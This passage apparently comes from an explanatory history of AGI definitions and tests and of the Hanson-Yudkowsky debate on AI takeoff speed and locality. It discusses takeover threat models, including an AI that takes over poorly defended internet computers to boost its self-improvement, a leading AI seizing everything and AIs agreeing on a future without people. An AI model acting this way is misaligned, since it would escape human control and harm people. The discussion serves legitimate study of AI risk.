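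Suppose the shortest program for each environment is 8 bits long. The alternator's score from these two environments is 1/256 × 1/2, and the learner's is 1/256 × 3/8 + 1/256 × 3/8. The learner scores higher because it does reasonably well in both. On a different reference machine, the shortest program for the second environment might be 10 bits long, which would cut that environment's weight from 1/256 to 1/1024.

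| | Reward for changing | Reward for repeating | Score if both take 8 bits | Score if they take 8 and 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternator | 1/2 | 0 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Learner | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0.0029 | 0.0018 |

The same agents are now ranked in a different order. The full definition sums over infinitely many environments instead of two, which makes it harder, but not impossible, for such a small change in the machine to reverse the order.

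Legg and Hutter compared several agents without calculating their scores. Deep Blue performs superbly in one complicated environment but fails in nearly all the others, so its score is very low. A simple program that records the rewards each action has brought, and usually repeats the best action, scores higher. A program that remembers two rounds instead of one does better still. One that looks two rewards ahead can also learn to climb a playground slide, giving up the small reward for resting at the bottom to get a larger one on the way down. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

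### What the formula leaves out

Nobody can compute an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because nobody can compute K, the length of the shortest program for a given job. A search can find shorter and shorter programs, but proving that one is the shortest requires ruling out every program shorter than it. Some of those run for a very long time without producing an answer, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which of them will ever finish.

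Legg and Hutter replied that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities at all, although they can only check for some of them. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed every one. Similarly, someone could build a Kludge AI to pass a fixed list of intelligence tests. This is a strong argument for having a definition as well as tests, but it doesn't establish what the tests should be.

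Legg and Hutter suggested running agents in a random sample of environments and replacing Kolmogorov complexity (K) with a computable measure that also accounts for a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure in the C-Test, a set of letter puzzles graded by complexity. The sequence *a, d, g, j*, continued by *m*, has a complexity of 9, and *a, a, z, c, y, e, x*, continued by *g*, has a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition that had yet produced a usable test, but objected that solving puzzles doesn't involve acting on the world. By 2011 Legg was working at DeepMind, then a small London company. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on building a practical test from the formula, which they described as "only asymptotically computable".

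The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem. Changing machines alters each K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. But the translation program can be long. Someone could design a machine on which the one-bit program "0" describes chess and every other program must begin with a hundred 1s. Chess would then have a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together would have at most 2^(−100). Deep Blue would outscore anything that played noticeably worse chess, whatever else it could do. Legg and Hutter proposed allowing only simple machines, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to choose one.

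The formula also ignores how much computation an agent uses. Each turn lasts until the agent has acted, so a program that searched for a trillion years before every move would score as well as one that found the same moves in a second. Legg and Hutter defended this against definitions like Wang's. They argued that if limits on computing are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition doesn't need to mention them, and if they aren't, it would be odd to deny that an incredibly powerful machine was intelligent. Nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

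The rat example is a good reply to the proposal to give extra marks for a small brain, but it doesn't answer the complaint about time. A rat that needed ten thousand years for each puzzle would not seem as intelligent as a person. AIXI has the highest possible score even though nobody can build it. Goertzel had good reason to include the phrase "using limited computational resources" in his informal definition, which MIRI quotes. The amount of computation that thinking requires is nearly the whole question in arguments about takeoff, because Solomonoff's and Yudkowsky's growth calculations depend on how much thinking a given amount of hardware can do.

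Legg and Hutter replied to critics who raised Block's lookup table or Searle's Chinese room that if a machine could succeed in a huge range of environments, they did not care whether it looked up its answers or understood anything. How their measure relates to human ability is less clear. They thought a person would do well in very simple environments, but weren't sure that people would outscore some learning programs in more complex ones, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing input from human senses. Any single environment as complicated as a kitchen also has almost no weight in the total score. The scale therefore has no obvious mark for "human level", the point from which people usually measure a takeoff.

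### Jobs, coffee and a university degree

Other researchers based their definitions on what people do. In a 2005 article in *AI Magazine*, Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". AI programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction they could do acceptably would measure progress. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints his sample of jobs, which included dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper, computer programmer, geographer, and marriage and family counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that this was far too difficult, and he replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

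Narrow machines can score well on the employment test. Farm machinery and factory equipment have taken over most of the work that people did in 1800, without any general intelligence. Nilsson guarded against this by arguing for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate machine for each. His proposal depends on this condition, because without it the test only measures automation.

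MIRI leaned towards Nilsson's test and suggested making it precise with a fixed list of jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. No human could pass them all, but MIRI argued that many unusually able people could pass nearly any of them given a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI should be able to train much faster.

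Nilsson also softened the test within his article. He first required programs to perform the jobs, but later required only the ability to automate them, since many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. This keeps wages and regulation from affecting the result, but somebody has to judge what a machine could do if anyone employed it. That may be difficult, because new technology often changes the work. The computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out in a chapter for the OECD that it may transform a whole process instead of doing what people did before.

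The coffee test is based on a remark by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who told *PC World* in 2007 that he doubted any robot would ever make coffee in a home it had never seen before. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) turned this into a test in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. The robot starts outside an ordinary home whose occupant has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's builders and no special knowledge of robotics. It has to knock, explain why it is there, wait to be invited in, find the kitchen and the coffee, make a cup to the occupant's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

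Adams and colleagues thought that a ten-year-old with a week's practice could make coffee in the vast majority of homes, and that cheating would be extremely difficult. Builders could give a robot a database of every coffee machine ever made, but could not program its movements in advance for every kitchen. They argued that the only reasonably economical approach would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore.

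This is a prediction about engineering effort, and such predictions have a poor record. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976, Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of an ultraintelligent machine. MIRI cites both claims and adds that an AI scientist of the 1960s might have taken a self-driving car for an AGI. Google made its car work partly by mapping the roads in great detail beforehand. A company could likewise train a robot in thousands of kitchens and produce one that makes excellent coffee but can't fold a shirt.

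The coffee test can also miss a general intelligence, since a brilliant machine without a body would fail it. In Foresight Institute's *AI: how close are we?*, J. Storrs Hall, a co-author of the 2012 paper, doubted that any existing robot could come close to passing. He hoped for usable robots in another decade and skilful ones a decade after that. A machine that improved itself by rewriting its own code would not need such robots.

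In Goertzel's "robot college student test", a robot has to enrol at a university, take classes in the same way as people do and get its degree. The test has the advantage of breadth, because a student has to learn new material in many courses over several years. But exams designed for people can mislead when a machine takes them. Davis explains that their designers assume that every candidate has the basic features of human intelligence. A law student who can answer questions about contracts can probably also read a contract, but a machine might have learned only to answer the questions. Legg and Hutter made the same complaint about IQ tests, on which a collection of specialised programs could score respectably and be nearly useless at anything else.

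Goertzel's requirement that the machine take classes in the same way as people is the best protection against this, because seminars, laboratory work and group projects are harder to prepare for than a written exam. But it shares some faults with Harnad's robot test, since the machine could fail because it lacks hands. The test also requires a degree, which many generally intelligent people never get.

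### The 2012 roadmap

Cohen (2005) had a more modest idea of what a test was for. In *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, published in the same issue of *AI Magazine* as Nilsson's proposal, Cohen considered what makes a challenge useful for helping AI researchers make progress. Adams and eleven co-authors, including Goertzel, shared this aim. They developed their proposals before and during a workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, in October 2009, and published them as a "roadmap" in 2012.

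"Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence" (2012) began without an agreed starting point or goal. It adopted Nilsson's goal of a system that could learn most of the jobs people do for pay, and it chose the abilities of a newborn child as the starting point. It mapped the development between them along two axes, each based on a theory of child development. One axis followed Jean Piaget's stages, from infants learning to grasp things to adolescents reasoning about hypothetical events. The other followed Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from the people and culture around them.

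They placed several scenarios on this chart as milestones. In one, a program would have to learn video games that its developers had never seen, using only the picture, the sound and the controller. In another, a robot or a simulated child would attend preschool. A typical task is to watch Ben move a ball from a red box to a blue one while Sam is out of the room, and then say where Sam thinks the ball is. In a third, an artificial student would join a real high-school class through a screen, and hidden staff could handle speech recognition if necessary. The coffee test was also on the chart.

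The group deliberately left open which abilities should come first. Robotics researchers usually wanted to start with perception and movement, while logic researchers preferred language and inference, so any fixed order would have favoured one camp. For the same reason, Adams and colleagues doubted that a successful competition could ever cover the whole roadmap.

They listed 14 broad areas of competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction, and suggested a rough way to measure progress. A system that performed well on tasks covering 25 per cent of the areas, in several scenarios, would represent interesting progress. At 50 per cent its creators could claim very substantial progress, and at 90 per cent that they were almost there. This measure treats the areas as interchangeable, so a system could score 90 per cent without being able to form new concepts. The group didn't believe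 the areas were interchangeable, and wrote that they would hesitate to call such a system human-level even if it answered questions vastly better than Watson, IBM's quiz-show champion.

They also recognised that a long list of tasks encourages builders to write a "big switch statement", a simple program that recognises each task and hands it to the right specialist program, which is the same idea as the Kludge AI. To discourage this, they recommended broad families of tasks in settings that the builders could not know in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool instead of a particular one. They added that many of the tasks required learning, so even the specialist programs would have to learn. That makes a big switch statement harder to build, but the group did not rule out the possibility that human intelligence is something like one.

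The roadmap did not settle what general intelligence is, and Adams and colleagues acknowledged that AGI researchers had no consensus on it. The researchers' goals differed too much for them to agree. Wang sorts AGI projects by whether they try to reproduce the brain's structure, human behaviour, the ability to solve hard problems, a set of mental functions, or a general principle of rationality. The best way to pursue one of these goals is usually a poor way to pursue the others, so a researcher simulating neurons had little reason to measure progress by compression, nor did Hutter have much reason to use the coffee test.

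People could run a compression contest or a coffee test, but a specialised machine might win it. Legg and Hutter's definition covered every computable task, but nobody could calculate a machine's score under it. No system came close to passing the harder tests, so researchers could disagree about them for years with little consequence.

A general test may not have been necessary for the argument about takeoff. Nilsson's sample of jobs includes "computer programmer", with the same weight as "dishwasher". A machine that could only program would score very poorly on his test, but it might still be able to start improving itself.

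## Hanson and Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, 2008–2011

Most of the proposed tests for AGI looked for a wide range of abilities, but Yudkowsky cared far more about one, the ability to do AI theory. In December 2008, he wrote that he expected the real explosion to begin when an AI could do this well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. He was then several weeks into an argument with Hanson on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, along with guest posts by Carl Shulman, a writer on AI risk, and the economist James Miller.

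The two men had already argued about this in 1998, but they agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would have an almost unprecedented impact. Hanson guessed that whole brain emulations (working software copies of particular human brains) would come first, in two to six decades. Yudkowsky thought an AI written directly by programmers would probably come first. Hanson thought they disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

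### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson based his expectations on a pattern he saw in very long-run growth, which stays roughly exponential for a long time and then switches rather abruptly to a much faster exponential.

| Era | Began, years ago | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million | 34 million years (size of the largest brains) |
| Humans | 2 million | A quarter of a million years (population) |
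| Farming | 10,000 | 900 years (output) |
| Industry | 200 | 15 years (output) |
| Next era | – | A week to a month |

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson wrote that output doubled about 60 times as fast under industry as under farming. He argued in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the industrial transition was still unfinished and that the doubling time was heading towards six years. Earlier transitions had sped up doubling by a factor of about 60 to 250, so another jump of that size would cut a six-year doubling time to between nine days and five weeks. Hanson expected the switch to this faster growth to take a few years at most.

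Hanson doubted that a takeoff would be local, not that it would be fast, since an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his later description of the scenario he rejected, in which a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in AI architecture and quickly pulls ahead. Yudkowsky wrote that most people who objected to his scenario objected to the "fast" part, but Hanson objected to the "local" part.

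Yudkowsky complained that the growth eras describe a pattern without explaining it. Hanson's forecast gave the same doubling time whether the next big innovation was a self-improving AI or a series of pills that each added five IQ points. Yudkowsky thought the pills might bring the doubling time down to about seven years, and that an AI would bring it far below a month. Hanson replied that his estimate allowed for not knowing which innovation would come next. He also put the probability that the pattern would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half. That seems about right for a pattern with three transitions, and it means the growth eras provide little evidence about self-improving AI in particular.

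Hanson checked Yudkowsky's theory against history. Yudkowsky thought the most important innovations were those that changed the process making the improvements, as sex changed evolution. If so, Hanson argued, growth should have accelerated most when such innovations appeared. Perhaps two of five dramatic events in the fossil record fitted this prediction. Farming fitted it badly, because few early farmers could write and writing did little to help them farm. Yudkowsky answered that population is a poor measure of progress in design. A new kind of wolf might hunt better but need more food, and the number of wolves would then fall. The wolf example is reasonable, but, as Hanson told him, the argument left very little data to test his theory against.

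### The chain reaction and the keyhole

Yudkowsky thought past growth had lacked strong self-improvement, his 2002 term for improvements that also improve the process that produces them. He compared such self-improvement to an atomic pile to explain why it might begin suddenly, an analogy Turing had used for minds in 1950.

The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further atoms that split because one atom has split. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago pulled a control rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in stages. The radiation rose and levelled off after each stage until the last, which brought *k* to 1.0006. The radiation then kept rising, doubling every two minutes.

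With *k* at 0.9994, one split leads to about 1,700 splits in total (1/(1 − 0.9994)) before the chain dies out. With *k* at 1.0006, the total has no limit. For an AI, *k* would be roughly the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky imagined a compiler that makes itself 20 per cent faster and uses the extra speed to look for more optimisations. The total gain reaches 24 per cent on the second pass and 24.8 per cent on the third, but never exceeds 25 per cent, because *k* is only 0.2. He thought Lenat's EURISKO had stalled for the same reason.

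The analogy, like his 1998 account of snaps and bottlenecks, explains why an AI might stall for years and then take off, but not why the takeoff would be fast. At a *k* of 1.0006, a chain reaction takes about 1,156 generations to double. The reaction in Fermi's pile doubled in two minutes because a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. If each generation had lasted a day, doubling would have taken more than three years.

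Yudkowsky separately argued that if an AI feeds its improvements back into its own design, progress should either peter out or explode. A soft takeoff would require diminishing returns of just the right strength, which he called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

A simple model, which Yudkowsky did not use, helps to test this. Suppose an AI's ability *y* grows according to

dy/dt = r·y^p

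where *r* sets the starting speed and *p* measures how strongly ability feeds back into growth. Let *y* start at 1 and choose *r* so that ability would double every year if *p* were 1. The time to become a thousand times as capable is then:

| *p* | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88 |
| 0.9 | 14 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 7 |
| 2 | 1.4 |

When *p* is above 1, ability eventually becomes infinite in the model, so Yudkowsky was right that the long-run outcome depends on a sharp threshold. But a wide range of values of *p* gives a takeoff lasting years. If the starting speed is a thousand times higher, every value in the table gives a takeoff of between half a day and about a month. The starting speed therefore matters at least as much as the strength of the feedback, and Yudkowsky's argument did not determine the starting speed. A commenter made much the same objection to his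 simplest equation, in which the growth rate can take any value and no threshold separates fast growth from slow growth.

### The commenters' objections

Yudkowsky admitted that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff. Real development would contain jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, and feedback would magnify them. He therefore offered only the qualitative prediction "AI go FOOM". A commenter named Phil asked why this wasn't a reason to say "I don't know what will happen". Phil argued that if Yudkowsky couldn't make quantitative predictions, he couldn't say that a takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months.

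Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to the asteroid Apophis. Someone can know that the region it must pass through to hit Earth is small without being able to predict its exact path. He added that the timescales of human action are a narrow part of the possible range, just as liveable temperatures are rare in the universe, so an AI would most likely be either very slow or very fast by human standards.

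Phil replied that an AI's speed wouldn't be random. It would start at human speed, because people would do all the early work of improving it, possibly for many years, and it would then depend for a while on the human economy to build its parts. This is the strongest objection in the thread. Astronomers can calculate the size of the region an asteroid has to hit, but Yudkowsky had only an intuition about how narrow his keyhole was, and Phil had given a reason to expect an AI to begin inside the keyhole.

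Another commenter, luzr, asked what a self-improving AI would improve. He suspected that the program would be small and that its human builders would already have optimised it well. The mind would consist mostly of a vast number of learned connections and coefficients, perhaps in a neural network, and the AI might understand these no better than people understand their own brains. He also thought that an AI would have to run experiments to gain new knowledge, so it could not work everything out in a cellar. His description fits the systems that developers later built well.

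Luzr conceded that such an AI might still build a better successor. Another commenter thought this concession removed most of the difficulty, since writing a better AI has the same effect whether or not the AI calls the result "self". That is correct, but training a successor can take a lot of computation and experimentation, while Yudkowsky had pictured an AI rewriting its own source code in memory.

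Someone else asked what starting point to use for timing a takeoff, since people had been using AI for fifty years, machines already beat people in many fields, and no single moment would mark the arrival of machine intelligence. This is again the problem of choosing a threshold, and it doesn't rule out a sudden acceleration.

### Chimpanzees and spare computers

Yudkowsky's best evidence against steeply diminishing returns came from human evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection works through small variations, without insight, yet brains kept improving without any obvious slowdown. He thought an intelligent designer should do at least as well.

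He also thought the difference between human and chimpanzee abilities suggested that a few final changes to a mind might produce an enormous leap. He called this only a light suggestion, because several million years is enough time for many separate adaptations. The evolutionary record is evidence against the idea that minds become drastically harder to improve just below the human level. It can't show what happens above that level, and an improvement that took evolution a hundred thousand years might still take engineers decades.

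Yudkowsky also expected an AI to benefit from a hardware overhang, meaning computing power that already exists but that nobody knows how to use for thinking. He imagined an AI that would need fifty years to carry out its planned improvements, but that then increased its computing power 10,000-fold by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet or legally renting a large number. Even if this made it only ten times as fast at improving itself, the fifty years would become five. Each later improvement would also have more effect because it would run on all the new machines. A single gain in hardware could therefore push *k* above 1, just as adding uranium can make a pile critical.

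This argument is a good reason to expect a faster takeoff, but rivals can rent computers too. An overhang gives a single project an advantage only if the others don't learn to use it in time.

### Knowledge or architecture

Hanson thought Yudkowsky put too much weight on clever design. He drew on the experience of Lenat, who had turned from EURISKO to Cyc after deciding that AIs learned slowly mainly because they had so little knowledge. Lenat wanted Cyc to grow until it had enough knowledge to read and ask questions on its own. If lack of knowledge was the main obstacle, as Lenat believed, even a much better architecture would still have to acquire an enormous amount of it, and one team was unlikely to get far ahead just by having a better idea.

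Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He turned McDermott's complaint about symbol names into a test that replaces every English name in an AI with a random symbol and checks what the AI can still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well, but Cyc would have little left except some simple mathematics. Hanson replied that a person would fail too, because nobody could hold a conversation if every word they spoke or heard turned into a new random symbol.

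Both were partly right. Yudkowsky correctly saw that typing facts into a database would not produce understanding. Hanson rated Cyc too highly, but he had good reason to doubt that architecture was all that mattered. Cyc's failure does not refute his view that capable systems need a huge amount of content, because an AI can learn the content instead of having people write it in.

In a 2010 post, Hanson made the same argument about cities. The land around New York was worth trillions of dollars, mostly because of how people had organised themselves there, and nobody fully understood why it worked. Yet nobody worried that a genius would discover the theory of cities, build a perfect one and use the profits to conquer the world. Cities improve through many small changes to parts that depend on each other, and Hanson thought minds did too. The comparison is weaker than it looks because people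 can copy software overnight and test a thousand versions of it, which they can't do with a city.

### Engelbart, leaks and trade

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool to show why he expected improvements to be shared. The company improves a set of tools, uses those tools to improve them further, and keeps nearly everything secret until it can dominate most industries at once. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

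Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of designing better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have saved it. He argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

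Yudkowsky first found the comparison with a self-improving AI flabbergasting, but it made more sense to him after he read some of Engelbart's 1962 paper. He explained the failure in terms of *k*. Suppose a word processor removes the labour of struggling with a typewriter, but that labour is only a tenth as much of the work of writing as the designer believes. An expected gain of 20 per cent becomes 2 per cent, because the computer does not help with the hidden mental work of finding good ideas. If a team produces only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by only half a per cent.

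This explanation is convincing, and it supports Hanson more than Yudkowsky seems to have noticed. A project can pull far ahead of the rest of the world only if it does most of the relevant work itself. Even an AI that replaced its own researchers might still depend on other people's chips, electricity, data and discoveries. Hanson had argued since 1999 that futurists imagine machines and colonies as far more self-sufficient than they are likely to be. Yudkowsky replied that advanced nanotechnology would let a project build what it needed from raw materials, but he accepted that nanotechnology might develop gradually in many countries at once.

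They also disagreed about why humans had so far surpassed chimpanzees. Yudkowsky emphasised better brains, while Hanson emphasised the barrier between species. Chimpanzees could not copy useful human genes, so the human advantage could spread only as humans did. Farming and industry, however, spread partly by imitation, and their pioneers gained much smaller leads. Hanson asked why one AI's discoveries would not spread to other AIs in the same way, and why an AI would fight when it could trade.

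Yudkowsky answered that a person can't install a better cortical algorithm. That explains how people could fall behind AIs, but not how one AI could get far ahead of all the others. He also argued that AI projects had very little in common, so they would struggle to use each other's improvements, and that big insights would widen the gaps between them. In his view, a system with a decisive lead and no concern for people would take everything instead of trading, just as it would choose a payoff of 1,000 over one of 10.

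Hanson accepted that such a system would fight, but thought people could see almost any technology as winner-take-all if they expected their rivals to see it that way. He worried that talking this way could cause the predicted conflict. He said Yudkowsky needed a much better argument to claim that AI was far more winner-take-all than anything before it. Yudkowsky also replied that, even if the takeoff was not local, several AIs might trade among themselves, take off together and agree on a future with no place for people. If he was right, sharing improvements among AIs would not make the takeoff safe.

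### Shulman on emulations

In Hanson's emulation scenario, dozens of groups would compete once a billion dollars bought a 1 per cent chance of success. He couldn't see how the leading group could be much more than a year ahead. That group would sell emulated workers as soon as they cost less than human ones, and the whole economy would speed up. Shulman argued that even this scenario could lead to a hard takeoff, because the first workers worth copying would be the engineers who improve emulations.

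He described the feedback with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years already spent on improving emulations. The project's hardware is *h*, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e(s)

With more knowledge, each emulation needs less computing power, so the same computers can run more researchers. Shulman mainly argued that the result depends heavily on *h*. A project with few computers might improve slowly, but one that suddenly controlled a large share of a country's server farms would gain far more from each advance.

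Some numbers, again not Shulman's, show the effect. Suppose the first doubling of knowledge takes a year on the original hardware:

| How *e* rises with knowledge | Ten doublings of knowledge, original hardware | With 100 times the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to *s* | 10 years | 5 weeks |
| As the square root of *s* | 75 years | 9 months |

More hardware makes an enormous difference even when returns diminish. The model assumes, though, that copies of researchers don't duplicate each other's work and never wait for slow experiments.

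Shulman thought a government would probably seize such a project and give it the hardware. Otherwise the project might sell music and games online without revealing who had made them, or make secret deals with billionaires. Hanson called Shulman's reasoning "a basic economic confusion". He argued that a company good at making emulations would get rich, but its rivals could invest in research too. The company would also give up rental income by using its own emulations. Shulman replied that only the company would know how to make emulations cheaply, so its money would buy much more research than anyone else's. Miller pointed out that a rival with good prospects could raise all the money it needed. The money wouldn't help the rival much, though, if the leader finished in five weeks.

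Shulman also argued that a project could copy a few carefully chosen people millions of times to get a loyal workforce with shared aims. Hanson doubted this would last, since even twins fight and ideologues split into factions. In Hanson's own scenario, competition keeps most emulations poor, and owners shut down those who can't pay their rent. Shulman argued that if emulations would accept this peacefully, they would also be obedient enough for a group to use them to take over the world, and that if they wouldn't, they would probably seize the owners' wealth.

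Hanson answered that repossessing computers and checking workers' records fell far short of a worldwide dictatorship. Shulman had still found a problem with Hanson's picture of a very unequal society that grows enormously fast and remains peaceful, but he did not show that one group would necessarily win.

Yudkowsky found emulations less interesting than self-improving AI because they were "just people in silicon instead of carbon". But he agreed that emulations could make a small lead decisive. If they ran at 10,000 times human speed, a team one day ahead of its rivals would have more than 27 years of emulated thinking time to work on its next improvement.

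### Hall and Goertzel

J. Storrs Hall took a position close to Hanson's in 2008, but argued from the AI's own interests. According to LessWrong's entry on takeoff, he thought many hard-takeoff stories were circular because they gave the AI superhuman abilities before it had improved itself. He argued that a young AI that tried to develop its own chips, software and factories would have trouble keeping up with a world full of specialists. It would do better to concentrate on whatever it did best and buy the rest.

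This is good advice for a machine that is still small compared with the economy. It also suggests that the AI's rate of progress would depend on everyone else's for some time. But a machine that could copy itself cheaply and do every job better than people might eventually stop needing human suppliers. It might also trade for years and still end up far richer than anyone else. Hall's argument gives reason to think a sudden escape from a basement is less likely, but it doesn't rule out a later concentration of power.

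Goertzel agreed with Hall that a new human-level AI would probably use its abilities to make money, and he thought companies and governments might spread its software through society. He doubted that it would go from human level to far beyond in five minutes, but considered five years reasonable. He called this a "semihard takeoff". It falls between the basement scenario and a gradual change over several generations. By LessWrong's definition it is soft, because it lasts for years, but it would still leave most governments very little time to work out what to do.

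### The live debate in 2011

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to Dai and Crowley's wiki guide to the posts, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson didn't read much into the shift because he thought contrarians usually won such debates.

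In a post a few days later, Hanson conceded that Yudkowsky's scenario made sense if enough powerful insights into thinking remained to be found. A team might build its first insight into an AI, which could then find the next one before the rest of the world did, and so on. He doubted that enough remained. Twenty insights that each made the system twice as effective would improve it about a millionfold, and he thought even that would be nowhere near enough to overtake the world. In his experience, AI researchers mostly rearranged a few old ideas about architecture and neglected content.

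Yudkowsky had conceded other points during the blog debate. After Hanson and another reader pointed him to economic research on the source of discoveries, he withdrew his claim that economists leave the subject to other fields. He accepted that a smooth path to nanotechnology was possible. He also admitted there were "small conceivable loopholes" in his case against a soft takeoff. For example, intelligent designers might run into diminishing returns where blind evolution had not.

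Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky gave up his main position on locality. Hanson asked what evidence there was for a long series of powerful insights, and whether Yudkowsky knew something that other researchers didn't. Yudkowsky set out his case more formally in a 2013 report on the returns to reinvesting intelligence.

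## Takeoff as a growth model, 2010–2023

After the 2011 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagreed about how many powerful insights into thinking remained, and neither had a way to count them. The argument gradually shifted to how much each improvement to a mind can speed up the next one. The philosopher David Chalmers had already worked out where the case for an intelligence explosion depends on this quantity.

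### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's argument so that an opponent would have to say which step was wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" was at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
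2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. There will therefore be AI++ before too long.

Every line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. "Before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so someone could accept every line and still expect a soft takeoff.

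The second premise assumes that people will create AI by a method they can extend. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to have children who are reliably smarter than any human before them. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a better emulation is only a more accurate copy. A learning program is more promising, since its builders can improve the algorithm or train it for longer.

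The third premise rests on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called this the argument's "most crucial assumption" and thought it was probably the best place to attack. Returns might diminish, with a 10 per cent gain leading to only a 5 per cent gain and then a 2.5 per cent gain, or greater intelligence might not make systems better designers.

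Chalmers defended the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in ability separated Turing, who designed a computer, from people who designed nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing relied on other people's mathematics and engineering and would not have designed a computer in the Middle Ages.

Chalmers still expected any real obstacle to be motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ might decide not to build a successor. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they generally thought the US government would not try to prevent the creation of AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

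He also noticed that if the thesis holds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricted the argument to scales that match people's intuitive sense of how intelligent something is. For readers who doubted that intelligence is a single thing, he gave a second version, which replaces intelligence with any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. Whether better programming would also bring better science or strategy then becomes a separate question.

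### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The speed of a takeoff depends on the size of the returns, not only on whether Chalmers's thesis is true. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much more thinking a project can do if it uses the results of its thinking to get bigger or faster computers or better algorithms. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and described three cases using the multiplication factor *k* from Fermi's atomic pile.

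| Case | *k* | Reason to expect it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | Below 1 | Each further gain takes exponentially more computing power | AIs as clever as John von Neumann aren't worth what they cost, and life goes on much as before |
| Combustion | Slightly above 1 | The world economy has grown roughly exponentially, and one AI is tiny beside it | Growth speeds up gradually as AIs do more of the work |
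| Explosion | Well above 1 | An AI can improve its own hardware and algorithms, as people never could | One system quickly gets far ahead |

Yudkowsky attributed the combustion case roughly to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

The 2013 report also discussed speed, which the 2008 analogy had left open. In Fermi's pile, about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released late, by the decay of fission products, and the reaction could not have sustained itself without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

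An AI would get prompt returns from rewriting software and renting servers, and delayed returns from new chip factories. Two AIs with the same total return could therefore take off at very different speeds. Yudkowsky expected prompt returns to be large enough for an intelligence explosion, but he had no measurement of them.

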